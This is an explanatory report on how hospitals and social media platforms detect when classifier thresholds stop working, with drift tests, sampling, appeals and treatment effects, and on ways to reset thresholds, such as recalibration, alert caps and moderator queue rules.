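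Both accounts could be accurate. Meta's results are averages, and a system that does much better in English could do worse in Palestinian Arabic without lowering the average much. The employees gave examples and impressions but no error rates, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may notice the software's failures more than its successes. Precision figures for each language would do much to settle the question, but Meta's summaries give only one figure for each platform.

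Meta also said in March 2026 that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. This could make comparisons with earlier years harder, as the new training for reviewers did. Unlike human labelling, AI labelling could also repeat the errors of the models that remove posts. If both sets of models misclassify harmful posts as harmless because of the same slang or dialect, prevalence will look lower than it is.

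Appeals are the other check on the software. YouTube now promises that a person will review every appeal against a decision about a video. At Meta, people usually handled appeals as of June 2026, according to the Financial Times. But the employees who spoke to the Guardian in November said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could correct a mistake, even if they knew someone at the company.

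## What monitoring caught and what it missed

Appeals and samples of what users see can show when a threshold has stopped working, but other signals are faster and take less work. A hospital or platform can count its alerts on the day they go out, without knowing whether any were right. A random sample takes longer because people have to judge thousands of cases, nearly all of them harmless.

| Signal | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
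|---|---|---|---|
| Alert count | the scores | a sudden rise or fall in flagged cases | whether the flags are right |
| Test on inputs | new cases and older ones to compare them with | that the cases look different | whether the model makes more mistakes |
| Complaints and overrides | staff who respond to flags | false alarms | missed cases, unless staff also see unflagged ones |
| Appeals | users who know about a removal | wrongful removals | missed abuse |
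| Outcomes | time | false alarms and missed cases | what would have happened without treatment |
| Random sample | people to judge each case | false alarms and missed cases | rare failures, unless the sample is very large |

### Counting alerts

A control chart, a tool from manufacturing, plots a number over time between limits that mark its normal range, and someone investigates when the number crosses a limit. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals adapt these charts to monitor their models.

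In the invented hospital, where 13.5% of patients normally set off an alert, a chart of the alert rate would catch one of the two failures much sooner than the other. Suppose the chart signals when the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal, a common limit. When healthy patients start to score higher, the rate rises to 23%, and the chart would typically signal after about 120 patients. When ill patients start to score lower, the rate falls only to 12%, and the chart would need about 4,700 patients to signal. If both changes happen at once and cancel out, it never signals.

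In the spring of 2020, a chart of alert numbers would probably have shown the change within a week or two of the first Covid-19 case, before nurses' complaints led Michigan to pause its alerts. Such a chart would not have helped with the veterans' risk score, because that score flags one in ten people by design, whatever the conditions.

An overall count can hide a local failure, such as the low scores on the Philips machine in St. Gallen. Hospitals should also count the cases that reach the model, because this count would have exposed the coding error in Aberdeen.

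### Testing the inputs

A drift test compares a batch of new cases with a batch of old ones. Software reduces each image or record to a list of numbers, measures how far apart the two batches are, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. If that is less than, say, 5% of the time, the software raises an alarm. The test doesn't use outcomes, so it can run long before anyone knows which patients were ill.

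*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group near Toronto took before and after Covid-19 arrived. The average AUROC of a model trained to detect 14 conditions hardly changed during the first wave, but a drift test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

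Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. But the X-rays may have changed without making the model worse, in which case both the drift alarm and the steady AUROC would be correct. AUROC alone can't show whether this happened, because it doesn't measure performance at a particular decision threshold.

The test's sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers could not explain. When they artificially changed the mix of patients in batches of 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients aged 65 or over. Smaller batches made the test much less sensitive. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase in the share of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need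 months.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They tested for shifts by comparing the model's outputs across different groups and periods. They found no significant shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but when they used 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

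The drift test also detected two changes at one hospital, where doctors had begun to order certain blood tests less often. The model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the drift test detected nothing. If a hospital tells the team running its models about such changes, the team doesn't have to rely on a statistical test to find them.

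Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after each alarm raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not retraining it. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the lack of an overall shift, and other researchers should confirm the figure before a hospital relies on it.

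Changes in the mix of patient groups are particularly hard to detect, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. A model for diabetic eye disease might do well on average but badly on images from poorly equipped clinics, and then be used mostly in those clinics. A hospital could track the mix if it recorded the relevant characteristic, but often nobody has identified which characteristic is relevant.

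### An alarm without harm, and harm without an alarm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a drift alarm can go off even when a model's predictions have not changed. A neural network turns an X-ray into a long list of internal numbers and calculates its predictions from them. The researchers changed these numbers in two chest X-ray models without changing any prediction. A drift test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

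The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. The internal test raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output test 52%. The change in the average predicted probability, which any hospital can calculate from its scores, was the best guide to how much worse the probabilities had become. But the internal test was the best guide to the loss of F1 at a fixed threshold, so a hospital can't rely on one signal for every kind of harm. The alterations were artificial, and both models had failed the accuracy standard the researchers set in advance.

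On platforms, the more worrying error is failing to detect that a model has got worse. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect toxic comments and tested it on later comments from the same public dataset. One of their monitors compared short sequences of letters in the old and new comments. Its score reached 0.08, far below the alarm level of 0.30. The share of comments that the model labelled toxic also barely moved. Yet the share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose by 1.2 percentage points, which a platform tracking only its users' language and its escalation rate would not have detected.

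Two kinds of monitor did raise an alarm in that test. One measured attacks on people's identity, such as their religion, and the other counted missed toxic comments. Both relied on labels people had already given the comments. A live platform wouldn't have those labels in time, so Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or rougher substitutes, but did not test them.

Another test applied a model to posts that people had written to fool classifiers. The language monitor reached 0.28, again just under the alarm level, while the share of missed toxic posts rose by 13 percentage points. This time the model's scores gave a warning without any labels, because the model became much less certain and rated more posts as toxic. Setting the language alarm at 0.25 would have caught this failure but not the smaller one.

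Xin and colleagues then retrained each model on 800 examples, most of them chosen because the model was likely to get them wrong. Sensitivity rose from 85% to 88% on the later comments and from 71% to 85% on the posts written to fool classifiers. Some of this gain may have come from new thresholds, because the researchers reset them for the retrained models using newer data but kept the old ones for the original models.

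### Complaints and overrides

Nurses complain when a system sends too many alerts, but complaints rarely reveal when it sends too few. A doctor at Penn who got fewer prompts about cancer patients, for example, had no obvious reason to complain. Complaints can also arrive one at a time, as the crash reports did at the Mayo Clinic, so nobody sees the pattern.

Overrides, in which a person rejects the software's recommendation, are easier to count. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system that tracks how often people and radiology software agree. The researchers treat agreement as an indicator of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. They tested the system in simulated use at two National Health Service sites in Britain.

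Agreement between readers and the software can rise because the software has improved or because tired readers have stopped checking. An override doesn't prove that the software was wrong. In the test at two London screening centres, readers overruled some correct flags. A hospital that counted those overrides as false alarms might have raised the threshold and missed more cancers.

Overrides can reveal missed cases only when people also see the cases that the software didn't flag. In breast screening, a person usually reads every mammogram, so a cancer that the software missed can turn up as a disagreement. On a hospital ward, the person who answers an alert doesn't see the patients who didn't set one off. The hospital could still find some of the misses by logging every emergency call for a patient who had no earlier alert, which would take little effort.

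### Appeals and user reports

On a platform, an appeal is the user's version of an override. It can reveal a wrongful removal because the user knows the post is gone. Appeals don't reveal abuse that stays up, since nobody has a decision to appeal.

The number of successful appeals depends on how many removals were wrong and how many affected users appeal. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals in the spring of 2020. If YouTube had made appealing harder, successful appeals might have fallen without any improvement in its decisions. Appeals also need human review, which the appeal over the Al-Shifa Hospital video did not get.

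User reports can reveal abuse that the software missed, but only if someone who sees the post objects to it. Nobody who watched the Christchurch attack live reported it during the broadcast. People in a group that shares coded insults are also unlikely to report one another, and outsiders who see the posts may not understand them.

### Outcomes, and how treatment changes them

A hospital eventually learns which patients became seriously ill, including those without an alert, so it can identify both misses and false alarms. But this can take months. Penn's model predicted death within 180 days, so Penn could not finish counting the model's June 2020 misses until December. Feng and colleagues suggest also tracking a related outcome that arrives sooner. For example, a hospital with a model for 30-day survival could check how well the scores predict survival after five days.

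A more serious problem is that alerts lead to prompt treatment, which may prevent the predicted illness. The records then show an alert but no illness, which looks like a false alarm.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients in the invented hospital would deteriorate without treatment. As before, the model flags 40 of them, along with 95 patients who would have been fine.

| | Flagged, then deteriorated | Flagged, did not deteriorate | Deteriorated without an alert | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent PPV |
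|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment prevents nothing | 40 | 95 | 10 | 80% | 30% |
| Treatment saves half of the 40 | 20 | 115 | 10 | 67% | 15% |
| Treatment saves 36 of the 40 | 4 | 131 | 10 | 29% | 3% |

The model makes the same predictions in every row, but its apparent PPV falls as the alerts save more lives. When treatment saves half of the patients, the apparent PPV is 15%, lower than in either of this hospital's real failures.

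Ansari, Baur and Admon simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026). They took a published model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered its patients' records as if alerts had led to extra treatment. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the apparent AUROC fell as low as 0.24, much worse than guessing, because the patients with the highest scores had become the least likely to fall ill.

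The researchers also simulated a million patients and 100 clinicians, varying how strongly the clinicians responded to alerts. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% too low and observed PPV about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. Errors of that size would make a true sensitivity of 80% look like 48%, and a true PPV of 30% look like roughly 10%.

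A hospital that believed those figures might abandon a useful model. Retraining could be worse, because the new version would learn from the records that patients with these warning signs usually do well, when in fact they did well because someone treated them.

### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose to add back the outcomes that the alerts prevented. If *a* is the share of all patients whom the alerts saved from the outcome, *d* is the share who had it anyway, and *m* is the share who had it without an alert, then:

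corrected PPV = observed PPV + *a* ÷ escalation rate

corrected sensitivity = 1 − *m* ÷ (*d* + *a*)

In the row where treatment saves half the patients, *a* is 20 in 1,000, *d* is 30 in 1,000 and *m* is 10 in 1,000. The corrected PPV is 0.148 + (0.020 ÷ 0.135), or 30%. The corrected sensitivity is 1 − (0.010 ÷ 0.050), or 80%. Both match the true values.

The difficulty is finding *a*, since nobody can observe an illness that didn't happen. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment:

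*a* = (share treated after launch × average benefit) − (share treated before launch × average benefit)

The benefit is how much treatment lowers the risk of the outcome, averaged over the patients treated in each period. If the invented hospital treated nobody before launch and all 135 flagged patients afterwards, and treatment lowered their risk by an average of 14.8 percentage points, *a* would be 0.135 × 0.148, or 0.020.

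In the simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. Real hospitals would have to estimate the benefit of treatment from their records, and doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. If the records leave out something that affects both the doctor's decision and the patient's recovery, the estimate will be wrong, and no test of the data can rule out such an omission. In the invented hospital, overstating the benefit by 5 percentage points would overstate PPV by 5 points.

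The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, which isn't true if staff look up scores below the alert threshold. It works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet apply to the best-known case, Epic's sepsis model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would avoid these assumptions. Feng and colleagues call this the best statistical approach but say that hospitals need to examine its ethics. Ansari and colleagues warn that once staff rely on a model, patients without alerts may get worse care. A silent run before launch avoids both problems, because alerts that nobody sees can't change anyone's treatment. But its results describe the patients of that period and become less reliable as conditions change.

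Alerts can also make a model look better than it is by prompting the orders that the definition of sepsis requires. This may have happened at Harris Health.

### Looking below the threshold

Reviewing flagged cases says nothing about the cases below the threshold, and on a platform almost all of those are harmless.

Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 unflagged posts break the rules. A random sample would need about 15,000 posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, because the chance of it including none is 0.9998 to the power 15,000, or about 5%. At one minute per post, one reviewer would need about six weeks of full-time work to check them.

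One violation is also too few to measure anything. The table shows roughly how many cases to label for more useful purposes, both on the platform and in the invented hospital, where the model misses 10 ill patients among the 865 it doesn't flag.

| Aim | Platform, 2 misses in 10,000 | Hospital, 10 misses in 865 |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one miss | 15,000 | 260 |
| Estimate the rate of misses to within a fifth | 480,000 | 8,200 |
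| An 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled | 118,000 from each period | 2,000 from each period |

A large hospital could do some of this. A platform has to be more selective, for instance by reviewing extra posts that score just below the threshold. If 1 in 100 of those posts breaks the rules, reviewing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would find posts that the model nearly caught, but a hateful post written in new coded language may score close to zero, so part of the sample has to come from the whole range of scores.

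DriftGuard's smaller failure would have been very hard to find by random sampling. About half of the comments in that test were toxic, so if the older comments had the same mix, the extra misses mean sensitivity fell by about 2.5 percentage points. On a platform where 1 post in 100 is toxic, that drop would add about 2.5 missed posts in every 10,000. The platform would have to label more than 350,000 posts from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

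The results also depend on who labels the sample, as Meta's new training for reviewers showed. Kore and colleagues add that a hospital must adjust its sampling when its patients change, or it will keep testing the model on a population it no longer treats.

### How often hospitals check

American hospitals have become more likely to check their models, although surveys can't measure how well they do it. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% for bias. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises the study behind these figures, which Paige Nong led. Hospitals with more money that built their own models were more likely to check them than hospitals that bought models from outside, even though bought models are more likely to have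 been developed on a different population.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 82% of hospitals in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most. Their figures for 2023 were 80% and 63%, so the 61% in Nong's study probably counts only hospitals that had checked most of their models.

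Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% monitored all or most. Respondents at another 18% didn't know whether their hospital did. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but included hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record. They found that 53% monitored most or all of their models. A third of the hospitals neither checked most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch.

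The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and only about half responded. "Monitoring" could also mean anything from a weekly alert count to a review of unflagged patients, so a hospital could truthfully answer yes and still have no way to detect a silent failure.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

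This schedule loosens review based on the number of patients, without requiring evidence that the software's performance is stable. A hundred patients are also too few to rule out a fairly common error. If the software made a bad decision for 2% of patients, there would still be a 13% chance that the first 100 included none.

Utah has stricter conditions for some other pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) requires a pilot that renews existing prescriptions to show consistent safety in its first stage before the second can begin. In another pilot, run by the company Legion, the department requires physicians to agree with the software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

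An agreement rate is better evidence than a patient count, but it describes only the patients seen so far. If a different group starts using the service a year later, the state will depend on the random samples, so their size will matter. If the error rate rose to 5%, a weekly sample of 10 prescriptions would have a 40% chance of including at least one error.

### How the main failures came to light

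The table separates failures in live use from those that researchers found in silent runs or old records. The last column lists what the published accounts leave unmeasured.

| Case | Setting | First signal | Delay | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | live | independent comparison of scores with outcomes | about three years after release | how much of the gap came from moving the model |
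| Michigan's sepsis alerts, 2020 | live | nurses' complaints | three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 patient | whether a smaller share of the alerts was correct |
| Penn's cancer model, 2020 | live | routine check | not reported | harm to patients whose doctors got no prompt |
| Veterans' risk score, 2019–2020 | live, with scores recalculated later | lower PPV in old records | about five years until publication | illness among veterans who stayed out of hospital |
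| Google's mammography model, London | silent run | recall rate above target | about two weeks | sensitivity at the first threshold, with any precision |
| Mia in Grampian | old records | recall rate of 48% | none, as the test affected no patients | the extra arbitration work for readers |
| ProFound AI in St. Gallen | old records | low scores on one machine | none, as the test affected no patients | sensitivity on that machine, with any precision |
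| German newspaper comments, 2020 | old records | staff decisions on every comment | found in a later study | false alarms at the normal rate of abuse |
| Christchurch video, 2019 | live | a user's report | 29 minutes after the video began | how many other violent broadcasts the software missed |
| YouTube without reviewers, 2020 | live | successful appeals | within a quarter | wrongful removals that nobody appealed |
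| Facebook without reviewers, 2020 | live | fewer actions on suicide and self-injury | within a quarter | prevalence of nudity and violent content |
| Meta's lower thresholds, 2023 | live | objections from users and employees | thresholds still low after two months | how many harmless posts and comments disappeared |
| Meta's higher thresholds, 2025 | live | random sample of views | one quarter | how much of the later rise came from new labelling |

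## Ways of resetting a threshold, and what each costs

When a threshold stops working, a hospital or platform can often reset it without changing the model. How it does this depends mainly on how many recent cases it has with known outcomes and how many alerts its staff can answer.

### Choosing a sensitivity on local cases

The most direct method starts with a target sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model should catch, say 60%. The hospital ranks its recent true cases from highest score to lowest and sets the threshold at the score where it has covered 60% of them. It then counts the non-cases that score at least as high to estimate how many false alarms to expect. Wong and colleagues used the same sensitivity to compare four health systems, and got thresholds from 14 to 37.

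The result is more precise when there are more true cases. With 35, a threshold meant to catch 60% of them might catch anywhere from about 44% to 76%. With 1,345, the number Michigan had in four months, the range is about 57% to 63%.

The cases must also resemble the patients the model will score. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the cases don't. They ran three unnamed commercial or research systems on about 46,000 Swedish mammograms. They set each system's threshold on a representative sample so that it would find as many cancers as two radiologists. Then they set it again on deliberately skewed samples and compared the results.

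| Sample used to set the threshold | Women it was then used on | Change in cancers found | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips machines | GE machines | 13% to 33% fewer | 39% to 78% fewer |
| GE machines | Philips machines | 11% to 33% more | 63% to 442% more |
| Cancers from later years, healthy women from earlier years | all | 17% to 19% more | 87% to 130% more |
| Cancers in women up to 55, healthy women over 55 | all | 16% to 27% more | 95% to 160% more |

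The error in the last row comes from the cancers in the sample. All three systems did worse on younger women, so a threshold low enough to catch the chosen share of their cancers is lower than necessary for everyone else. The healthy women in the sample don't affect a threshold chosen for its sensitivity, only the hospital's estimate of how many false alarms it will get.

The study overstates some of these effects because it compared thresholds that caught different shares of cancers. The threshold from the representative sample caught 54%, while the researchers set those from the skewed samples to catch 58%. They had aimed for the same number of detected cancers per 1,000 women but assumed slightly fewer cancers in the skewed samples. This mismatch inflates the last two rows of the table. It also seems to explain nearly all of another result, in which leaving out the few women with the densest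 breasts raised false positives by 27% to 35%. The threshold set without those women caught 58% of cancers among all women, as intended. The mismatch is less likely to explain the results for different machines, since some go in the opposite direction and others are far too large.

A hospital can't reuse another product's correction either. These three systems needed a higher threshold on Philips machines than on GE machines, but Blum and colleagues found the reverse for ProFound AI in St. Gallen.

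### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A hospital may learn that an illness has become rarer long before it has enough new cases to choose a threshold in this way. If its model's scores are calibrated probabilities, the hospital can instead use a formula from *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The formula uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 10% is odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.111.

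corrected odds = original odds × (new prior odds ÷ old prior odds)

The prior odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence. If prevalence in the invented hospital falls from 5% to 2.5%, the prior odds fall from 0.0526 to 0.0256, and the hospital multiplies every patient's odds by the ratio of the two, 0.487. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% then has a corrected risk of 5.1%. To keep sending alerts at a real risk of 10%, the hospital would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to 18.6%.

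The correction is valid only if the proportions of ill and healthy patients have changed but the data the model receives about each group follow the same pattern as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this a *prior probability shift*. Flores and colleagues think it fits many clinical problems, because a disease tends to produce the same signs whether it is common or rare.

The pandemic may well have broken that assumption, since many patients without bacterial sepsis had a fever. In the invented hospital, healthy patients started to score higher, which raised alerts from 135 to 230 per 1,000 patients while prevalence stayed at 5%. If the hospital didn't know this and estimated prevalence from the alert rate, using its old sensitivity and specificity, it would conclude that prevalence had risen to nearly 19% and multiply everyone's odds by 4.3. A patient's predicted risk of 3% would rise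 to 12%. The correction would make the hospital send even more alerts, although it already had too many false ones.

Often the hospital knows only roughly how common the illness has become. Flores and colleagues suggest that the model then needs good calibration only over the range of scores where the threshold might fall. If prevalence is between 2.5% and 5% and the hospital wants to act at a real risk of 10%, that range runs from 10% to 18.6% on the original scale. Errors among patients who score 1% or 60% would not change who gets an alert.

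### Refitting the score

With enough outcomes from recent patients, a hospital can estimate the correction instead of deriving it from prevalence. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* describes the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

The intercept, *a*, raises or lowers everyone's odds by the same factor. The slope, *b*, spreads the predictions out or pulls them together. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5, the original predictions were too extreme. The new formula then turns a 90% risk into 75% and a 10% risk into 25%.

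A hospital with few recent cases can keep the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* compares this method with others. The method has the same form as the prevalence correction. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model that came to overstate risk by a factor of 2.7, would have needed an intercept that cut every patient's odds by roughly two-thirds. A predicted risk of 10% would then have become just under 4%.

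Refitting the line doesn't change the order of the patients, so AUROC stays the same. Keeping a 10% threshold on the new scale flags the same patients as moving the threshold to the matching point on the old scale.

A single threshold also can't repair a model that has gone wrong in different ways for different patients. At Penn, raising the model's intercept enough to correct the scores of cancer patients without recent blood tests would have overstated the risk for those with tests. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* notes that simple updates work poorly when the effects of individual predictors have changed, and that researchers may have to re-estimate those effects.

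### Retraining or switching off

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 medical studies that tried to keep a model working as conditions changed. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that assessed it over time. Discrimination, which is a model's ability to rank cases and is measured by AUROC, clearly worsened in only 3 of 12 studies, and those 3 used data from the same hospital.

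Updating generally preserved calibration but preserved discrimination less reliably. This is unsurprising for methods that only rescale the score, but retraining didn't always preserve discrimination either. Retraining improved calibration in five studies, though often no more than rescaling did. It therefore isn't worth the extra effort if the only problem is that a model's probabilities are too high.

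Retraining can help when the inputs have changed. At one hospital that replaced its record-keeping system, retraining on the previous year's data protected the model's ability to rank patients. Asking clinicians to group the old and new inputs by meaning also worked, but mapping the codes automatically failed. One team in the review built a procedure that compares several kinds of update and picks the simplest one that does about as well as the rest. The procedure tended to choose more complex updates when calibration had worsened more and when there was more new data.

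The review is weak evidence about alerts because 13 of the 15 studies used logistic regression and because it calls for more research on how these changes affect clinical decisions. Retraining also usually changes the scale of the scores, so the hospital has to choose a new threshold. The records of patients saved by alerts can bias the new model.

Switching a model off needs no new data, so a hospital can do it the same day. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals using such alerts have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly. A hospital that switches its model off loses whatever benefit the alerts provided. At Michigan in 2020 that benefit was probably small, but a hospital with a more accurate model would lose more. The hospital would also need another way to find its sickest patients, which may be difficult if staff have come to rely on the alerts.

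### Fixing the number of alerts

A hospital that has no data on recent outcomes can still match the number of alerts to its staff by ranking patients by score and flagging the top tenth, or as many as its nurses can see. The threshold then moves automatically as scores change. This method requires only the scores, so it works from the first day of a crisis.

Counts from 24 American hospitals in 2020 show what such a rule would have done. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 case, 9.4% of patients set off an alert each day. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 6,634 patients.

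| Rule, three weeks after the first case | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as before | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| Same number of alerts as before | 953 | 14.4% |
| Same alert rate as before | 622 | 9.4% |

Holding the rate at 9.4% would have removed 741 alerts a day, more than half of them. Nurses would have had about a third fewer alerts than before the pandemic, just as their patients were becoming sicker. If the patients who stayed away in 2020 were mostly healthy and never set off alerts, this rule would have silenced about 330 alerts a day that the hospitals had previously considered worth answering.

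Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the number of sepsis cases the rule would have missed is unknown. For example, if 12% of the 741 alerts were correct, as in the 2021 test at Michigan, the rule would have dropped 89 correct alerts a day. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the rule drops the lowest scores first. A fixed number would have been better than a fixed rate if the same nurses had still been available, but in April 2020 many were busy with Covid-19.

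With a cap on alerts, the same score can also trigger an alert on a quiet day but not on a busy one. A hospital that uses a cap should therefore track the patients who would have crossed the old threshold. If more of them start to deteriorate without an alert, the hospital needs more staff rather than a higher threshold.

### Muting repeated alerts

Many hospitals limit repeated sepsis alerts by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. The threshold stays the same, but staff get fewer alerts about patients who score above it.

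Researchers disagree about how safe this is. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence in their four health systems and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, although most of the remaining alerts were false. They recommend silencing for hospitals that use Epic's second version. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence, using scores from a silent run at three Boston-area hospitals in 2024. When they evaluated each prediction separately, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

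Tuttle and colleagues think the likely reason is that early false alerts hid later, correct ones. The timing makes this plausible. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. A false alarm soon after arrival could therefore silence later alerts during the hours when sepsis was most likely to begin. But they did not test this by counting the patients whose only useful alert came while alerts were silenced.

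The lower AUROC may not mean that staff would have missed more patients. Muting also removes repeated alerts after a correct first one, which a nurse already treating the patient may not need. The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things. Wong and colleagues counted the alerts that muting prevented, but not the cases it might have hidden. They also studied locally trained models, whereas the Boston hospitals used Epic's standard one.

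Hospitals could reduce the risk by ending the mute early when a patient's score rises sharply. Before adopting any muting rule, they could also test it on past scores and count the septic patients who would not have had an alert in time.

### Choosing what moderators review

Platforms face the capacity problem every day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023. Fixed thresholds can send reviewers more posts than they can handle on a busy day, and leave them with spare time on a quiet day when they could have checked posts just outside the review range.

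Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that raises the threshold for human review as the queue grows. For each post, the rule estimates the harm of letting software decide alone, whether by leaving up something harmful or removing something harmless. It sends the post to a person only if that harm outweighs the delay to other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Lykouris and Weng also reserve one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve future decisions, because software can't learn from posts that no reviewer labels. They support the design with proofs and simulations, but they assume that reviewers are always right and did not test the design on a live platform.

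A platform must also decide which posts deserve the reviewers' time. In Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, the researchers compared two rules. One sends moderators the comments with the highest predicted probability of being toxic, *p*. The other sends those with the highest value of *p* × (1 − *p*), which peaks at a probability of 0.5, where the model is least certain. The benefit of either rule depends on its *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong:

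accuracy with review = accuracy without review + share reviewed × review efficiency

Suppose software is right about 95% of comments and moderators review 10% of all comments. Their corrections raise accuracy to 98% if review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the software got wrong, is 30%, but only to 96% if it is 10%.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on both Wikipedia comments and comments from about 50 news sites. A standard model's AUROC fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites. In both settings, reviewing uncertain comments gave better overall results than reviewing the most toxic-looking ones. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points in some comparisons. Reviewing the most toxic-looking comments became more efficient once moderators could review a large enough share of comments, and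 that share was smaller on the news sites. Even then, reviewing uncertain comments gave the better combined AUROC.

The experiment used simulated moderators who never made a mistake. It also weighted all errors equally, regardless of harm, so a missed threat counted the same as a missed insult.

### Meta's moving calibration

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system Meta has used that continually adjusts its scores. It combines many risk models, each built for a kind of violation such as nudity or hate speech. A score of 0.8 may mean different things in different models, and those meanings change as users find ways around the filters.

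The system divides each model's scores into bands. For each band, it compares the scores with reviewers' severity ratings for the same posts and calculates a factor that converts scores into severity. For example, if posts that score about 0.8 for hate speech have an average severity of 0.4, the system multiplies scores in that band by 0.5. It converts all of a post's scores this way and uses the highest result as the post's predicted severity. It also takes into account how many people are likely to see the post and how quickly that number is growing.

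Every five minutes, the system updates the factors with new decisions from reviewers, giving less weight to older ones. To keep learning about models whose posts rarely reach a reviewer, it also adds a bonus to scores in bands where it has little recent evidence, so that reviewers see some of those posts. Computer scientists call this a *bandit* method, after a gambler choosing between the best slot machine so far and the others.

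This lets Meta respond to a new kind of abuse without retraining its main models. After the 2021 final of the European football championship, some users posted racist emojis about Black players. Meta quickly wrote a rule that flagged those emojis in posts about football, and the system learned from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give it. That weight falls once such a trend passes.

Meta compared the new system with its previous one over 12 days in August 2021, with the same reviewing capacity. *Integrity value*, which multiplies a post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, was 13% higher under the new system. The confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year, the work of roughly 400 full-time reviewers, to match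 the new one.

During the test, Meta dropped the results for Dari, Pashto and Urdu because of "world events", presumably the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan that month. The test therefore leaves out the markets where conditions probably changed most. Leaving harmless posts alone also adds nothing to integrity value, so the metric doesn't show whether wrongful removals rose or fell.

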